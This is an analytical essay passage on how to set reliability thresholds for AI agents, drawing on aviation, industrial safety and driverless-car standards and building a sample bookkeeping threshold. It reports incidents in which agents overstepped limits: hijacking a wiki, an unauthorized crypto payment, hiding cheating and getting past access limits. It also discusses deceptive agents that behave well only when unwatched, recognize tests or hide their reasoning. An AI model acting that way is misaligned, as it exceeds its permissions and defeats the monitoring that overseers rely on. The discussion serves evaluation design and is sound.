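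Reports like these are valuable because they reveal kinds of failure that few people would have tested for. The agent was doing ordinary research and should have given up when it reached a locked page. The reports also show how long a failure can go unnoticed, and give developers something specific to fix. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

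But the reports don't give a failure rate. OpenAI hasn't said how many tasks the agents performed, so its count of incidents has the same problem as Tesla's count of crashes.

The number 19 isn't a full count either. OpenAI chose not to disclose the hijacking of a German-language wiki because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, from Engadget. Outside researchers found it and later reported that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. It's also unclear how to count the wiki case, because the agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, which could be counted together as one incident or each as a separate one.

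A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so a longer list could mean a more honest company rather than a more dangerous agent. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects 44 cases from across the industry, has the same limitation. It warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

OpenAI used an AI monitor to check tens of millions of its internal agent runs, AI News reports. About 1,000 runs triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. By the rule of three, no failures in 10 million runs would mean a failure rate below about one in 3 million. This would be excellent evidence if the monitor caught every failure. But many of the published incidents came from training and evaluation runs, which OpenAI didn't fully monitor until afterwards,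 so a rate for one kind of use doesn't apply to another.

Better reporting rules could fix some of this. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI now plans to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with more time for complex ones. OpenAI also told them that the industry has no common standard for disclosure. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, from The Next Web, points out that the wiki case fits neither category neatly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as agents' tool use and written reasoning for investigators. This information would help explain individual failures. To estimate a failure rate, developers would also have to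 publish how many tasks of each kind their agents performed, much as Waymo publishes its mileage.

### An agent that waits for an opportunity

All the statistics so far assume that failures happen by chance. They don't apply if an agent misbehaves deliberately, because it might behave perfectly whenever it thinks someone is watching and fail only when it expects to get away with it. More clean tests wouldn't help, since such an agent would pass them all.

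A clean test record can all but rule out carelessness without making deception any less likely. Suppose that before testing, testers think there is a 90% chance that an agent is safe, a 9% chance that it is careless and destroys data once in 10,000 tasks, and a 1% chance that it is deceptive and behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do harm. After 3 million tasks without an incident, they can practically rule out that it is careless. But a safe agent and a deceptive one would both have produced this record, so the chance that the agent is deceptive rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

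Most of the failures that OpenAI has published look less sinister than this. In two of the cases Forlini describes, the models wrote in their reasoning that they weren't sure their actions were permitted or ethical, and then went ahead. They seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks, and someone who read the reasoning could see what had happened. The attempts to hide cheating are more worrying, but they don't show that any model was waiting for a chance to do something much worse.

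Even these ordinary cases depended on opportunity, though. One model made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet, which it could do only because the task gave it a chance to find the wallet's access details in public. Suppose one task in 100,000 offers an agent something valuable that it shouldn't take, and the agent takes it half the time. A trial of 30,000 tasks would have only about a 26% chance of including even one such opportunity.

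Testers can plant opportunities to steal instead of waiting for them to arise. If an agent ignores all of 299 planted wallets, it probably takes fewer than one in 100. If real opportunities arise in one task in 100,000, the agent would then steal less than once in 10 million tasks. To show this from ordinary tasks alone, testers would have to observe 30 million of them without a theft.

This works only if the agent can't tell a planted wallet from a real one, and GPT-5.2 easily recognized traditional tests. Tests built from real conversations are more promising. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. But real conversations rarely contain a chance to steal a fortune or disable a monitor, and adding one could reveal the test. A deceptive agent could also ignore small opportunities and wait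 for one too dangerous for testers to make real.

Reading the agent's reasoning can help, as long as the reasoning is honest. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Limiting access doesn't depend on knowing the agent's intentions, since an agent that can't reach the backups can't destroy them, whether by accident or on purpose. But the limits need to be tested against an agent that is trying to get past them, and in several of OpenAI's published cases agents got past such limits.

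## How could a reliability threshold be written?

A usable reliability threshold has to specify the tasks and conditions it covers, what counts as a failure, how severe each kind of failure is, the unit of exposure, the permitted failure rate, the confidence a test must give, and whose performance, if anyone's, the system has to match.

Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent as "99.9% reliable" to small businesses with 500 transactions a month each. The seller and a customer could both be honest and still disagree about whether the claim is true:

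| Component | What the seller could mean | What the customer could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and conditions | Typed invoices from regular suppliers | Anything, including photos of crumpled receipts |
| Failure | The agent crashed or gave up | The books are wrong |
| Severity | Every failure counts the same | No money goes to the wrong account |
| Exposure | One transaction | One month's books |
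| Permitted rate | An average over all customers | A limit for every customer |
| Confidence | One failure in a test of 1,000 | Near certainty |
| Comparator | Better than a typical bookkeeper | Better than the bookkeeper the customer had before |

Some of these gaps are large. If the agent gets 99.9% of transactions right and its errors are independent, 39% of monthly accounts still contain at least one error. The same average could mean that the agent gets 10% of transactions wrong for one customer in 100 and makes no mistakes for the rest. One failure in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly five in 1,000.

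### What aviation requires

Aviation's well-known limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from guidance on certifying an aircraft's systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, sets a limit for each class of severity:

| Class | Effect on people aboard | Limit per flight hour, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
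| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each "failure condition" (each distinct way the systems can fail), not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe every 10 million hours on average.

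British regulators derived a numerical limit for catastrophic failures in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

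These were rough guesses, but the FAA has kept the values because aircraft certified this way have been acceptably safe in service. It warns that they aren't goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the part almost never breaks.

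Aircraft manufacturers combine the measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together, rather than first testing an aircraft for 3 billion hours. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which manufacturers write down what the system must do and check the design against it, with more rigor where failures would be more severe. Development assurance would be hard to copy for AI agents. A language model's behavior comes from training, so engineers have no design to compare with the requirements line by line.

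### Per demand or per hour?

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two ranges of permitted failure rates, which the manufacturer PR electronics lists in a guide:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
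| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The per-demand range is for safety functions that people rarely need, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly range is for functions in frequent or continuous use. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the same distinction. The two ranges agree for a function that a plant needs about once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one failure in 1,000 demands would be one failure in about 9 million hours.

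Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the standards body's own explanation. For a rarely needed function,

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

The formula is useful for AI agents because companies often put an automatic check between an agent and the outside world. Suppose a payment filter misses one wrong payment in 1,000. If the agent proposes one wrong payment a month, one gets through every 83 years on average, but if it proposes 100 a day, one gets through every ten days. So a claim that a filter is 99.9% effective means little unless we also know how often the agent makes mistakes. Omron adds that the formula works only if the filter and whatever it protects against fail independently. A filter that uses the same language model as the agent could easily accept the same fake invoice.

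### Legal standards for driverless cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that driverless vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make Britain's roads safer. This part of the act isn't in force yet.

The government published draft principles in June 2026. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes holding the vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and no higher, noting that this is already stricter than the standard of the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this was still too low for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

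The draft sets no failure rate. The government considered requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a company had met the target. It also said that crash rates vary by type of road, that some police forces' records are unreliable, and that collision figures arrive too late to help officials decide whether to let the cars drive. It therefore proposes ten principles about behavior, such as obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding safely to the emergency services.

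Standards like these can catch failures that crash rates miss. Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026 would have broken both principles, although nobody was hurt. But the principles set no limit on the number of violations, so a car that handles 9,999 roadworks correctly and drives into the next might pass or fail depending on which official assesses it.

People also disagree about who counts as careful and competent. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining this as a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Britain's Law Commissions had suggested a far stricter alternative standard, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. International rules also leave the question open. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever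 global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires cars to match or exceed a competent human driver and manufacturers to keep monitoring them after deployment (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it has applied the comparison, and no single method counts as best. The rules should take effect in early 2027 unless enough countries object within the six-month period the United Nations (2026) announced.

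A footnote in the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. British regulators used the same number for Concorde's systems, but applied it to severe accidents, each of which could kill everyone aboard.

A per-hour limit is also stricter per mile for faster vehicles. At 25 miles per hour, the EU's figure allows 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, below the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers. At 60 miles per hour, it allows 0.17. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet meets the limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The EU offers the figure as a criterion for bringing vehicles to market, so manufacturers have to rely mostly on analysis and simulation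 to show that they meet it.

### A fixed number or a comparison with people?

People can reasonably disagree about where to set an absolute limit. Comparing a system with people avoids some of that argument by starting from a level of risk that society already accepts. But it requires good data on how often people fail, and the standard changes as people get better tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that the right comparison for a driverless car may be a person with modern driver-assistance features. By the same logic, the right comparison for a bookkeeping agent would be a bookkeeper who uses AI to look for errors. An agent that met the standard in 2026 could then fall below it in 2028 without becoming less reliable.

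The choice of people matters even more than the choice of tools. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, replaces METR's fixed success rates with a comparison to METR's human testers. It writes METR's success curve, for a task that takes d minutes, as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₂ d)),

where a is higher for better performance on short tasks, and b is negative because success falls as tasks get longer. People have their own values, a_h and b_h. The two curves cross at

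d = 2^((a_h − a)/(b − b_h)),

and the post calls this length the agent's human-relative horizon. For GPT-5 it was 269 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours.

Human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Its success rate fell with task length almost exactly as fast as people's did (b was −0.40, against −0.38 for people), so the two lines cross only at a very long task length, and a small error in either slope moves the crossing greatly. The author warns against taking the number literally.

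METR has said that its testers didn't have strong incentives to succeed. On the fitted curve, they completed 16-hour tasks 22% of the time. If better-motivated people could complete them 50% of the time, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, with no change in the model's results. The author replies that the forecast date for matching people at every task length moves much less, from early to late 2026. That is a fair defense of using the method to forecast, but it doesn't help an employer deciding whether to give the model a two-hour task today.

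Parity with people can also mean that both are unreliable. At GPT-5's crossing point, the model and the testers each have about a 35% chance of success, according to the curves. An employer who needs a task done 99% of the time would have to reject both or pay someone to check the work.

### Is parity enough when mistakes repeat?

If a million businesses each have a human bookkeeper with a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the annual tax deadline, about 1,000 businesses miss it every year. If they all switch to one agent with the same average failure rate, but all of its failures come from a single shared fault, the pattern changes. In most years nobody misses the deadline, and about once in 1,000 years everybody does.

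The averages are equal, but an insurer that can easily pay 1,000 claims a year could go bankrupt if it received a million at once. Shared mistakes have some advantages. The tax office would probably extend the deadline if everyone missed it, and one engineer can fix the fault for every customer. But neither helps much if the agent has sent a million irreversible payments to the wrong account.

Parity per task also doesn't prevent the total number of failures from rising. If driverless cars crash 10% less often per mile but drive 20% more miles than the cars they replace, the number of crashes rises by 8%. This could easily happen, since robotaxis often drive without passengers. Britain's second aim, that the roads should be safer overall, addresses this, and a threshold for AI agents could include a similar condition.

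The FAA warns that failures that look independent may not be, and it calls for specific studies of how one cause could disable several systems. An agent's threshold could also limit how many customers a single fault can reach, for example by requiring that each new version go to only 1% of them for the first month. Matching the human error rate seems good enough for small, scattered mistakes, but the permitted rate should be well below that for severe mistakes that can affect everyone at once.

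### Three possible designs

A single definition of AGI could include reliability. It might require a system to match skilled adults on most cognitive work, taking into account how often it makes mistakes and how serious they are. The best argument for this is that people who hear that AGI has arrived will assume they can hand work over to it. A company would also find it harder to announce AGI based on benchmark averages, as happened in September 2026.

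No single failure rate suits all cognitive work. A rate strict enough for prescribing drugs would exclude a system that could run most offices, while meeting a rate loose enough for writing advertisements would not be evidence of safety. Testers would also need time to show that severe failures were rare, so systems would be labelled transformative late. Governments could spend years preparing for transformative AI that already existed in laboratories.

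There could instead be separate thresholds for capability and for fitness to work unsupervised. Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels are a starting point. At Level 2 an AI acts as a consultant when a person asks it to, at Level 4 it leads the work while a person gives guidance or does parts of it, and at Level 5 it is fully autonomous. Greater capability makes higher levels possible, but people can choose a lower one. With separate thresholds, the capability threshold can serve as an early warning, as danger thresholds should, and people can use a stricter test to decide when supervision can end.

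The autonomy levels describe what the human does and what the AI does, but they include no failure rates, so someone would have to add them. Morris and colleagues expect that "Expert AGI" would probably reduce the risk of doing tasks incorrectly, which is plausible for common mistakes but much less certain for rare ones. The levels are also coarse, since the same agent might be fit for Level 5 when it sorts receipts but only Level 2 when it sends money. Companies would also still announce the capability milestone, and most people would think it was the important one.

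A profile would replace the single threshold with a list of an agent's permitted uses and measured failure rates in each domain. A hospital or an accounting firm would learn far more from this than from the word "AGI". Regulators already work this way in some fields. California banned Waymo from freeways while its cars kept driving on city streets, and a license to drive a car doesn't cover trucks. Morris and colleagues likewise recommend that developers document how a model's performance varies across tasks.

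But a forecaster can't easily bet on a table with 100 rows, and voters and legislators won't read one. Sellers could test only the domains where their agents do well. Many jobs also combine domains, so an agent might pass separate tests for reading emails and making payments, then fail when an email tricks it into making a payment.

### A sample threshold for a bookkeeping agent

Under either of the last two designs, somebody has to write thresholds for particular jobs. One for an unsupervised bookkeeping agent could look like this:

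| Component | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tasks and conditions | Record transactions, reconcile bank accounts and pay approved suppliers up to $5,000, for businesses with up to 500 transactions a month; no tax returns; named versions of the model and its tools |
| Failure | An entry or proposed payment that two accountants judge to be wrong, without knowing who did the work |
| Severity | Four classes, by cost to the business |
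| Exposure | One transaction |
| Permitted rate | A separate limit for each class |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit |
| Comparator | None; the limits depend on what failures cost |

The threshold also needs a limit on requests for help, such as one per 200 transactions. Otherwise an agent could pass by referring every difficult transaction to a person.

As in aviation, each class of failure here must be 100 times rarer than the one below it. The costs also rise 100-fold, so at the limit no class costs more than 5 cents per transaction. All four together cost at most 20 cents, or $100 a month for a business with 500 transactions, which the owner can compare with a bookkeeper's wages. The last column of this table assumes that 500 such businesses take part in the test:

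| Severity | Cost of one failure | Limit per transaction | Clean transactions needed | Time with 500 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Up to $5 | 1 in 100 | 299 | Under an hour |
| Major | $5 to $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 days |
| Severe | $500 to $50,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 year |
| Catastrophic | $50,000 to $5 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 100 years |

If checking a transaction costs $2, the test for major failures costs $60,000, which is affordable. Like any test that allows no failures, it would reject many good agents. An agent with half the permitted error rate would have a 22% chance of passing. Testing 170,000 transactions and allowing up to ten errors would raise that chance to about 76%, but would cost $340,000.

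The 30,000 transactions should also come from many businesses, because an agent that misreads one supplier's invoices will probably do so every month. Checking 100 transactions at each of 300 businesses takes as much work as checking 500 at each of 60. If none of the 300 businesses has a recurring fault, such faults probably affect fewer than 1% of businesses. The same result from 60 businesses would show only that the rate is probably below about 5%.

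A test of 3 million transactions would cost $6 million and take longer than the model stays in use. Adding an automatic check can make a much smaller test sufficient. Suppose a simple program blocks any payment whose bank details don't match the business's list of approved suppliers. If the agent proposes no wrong payments in the 30,000 transactions, it proposes them less than once in 10,000 transactions. If the program also blocks all of 299 planted wrong payments, it misses fewer than one in 100. Wrong payments would then go through less than once in a million transactions, provided that the agent's failures and the program's are independent. They should be as long as the agent can't edit the list of suppliers, because the program never reads the invoice that fooled the agent. Severe bookkeeping errors that don't involve a payment would need a separate check.

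The catastrophic limit has to rely on design, as it does in aviation. The agent should have no permission to delete the books, another company should hold the backups, and the bank should cap how much the agent can pay in a day, all of which engineers can inspect.

If the seller changes the model every two months and repeats the $60,000 test each time, testing adds 12 cents per transaction with 500 customers and about a tenth of a cent with 50,000.
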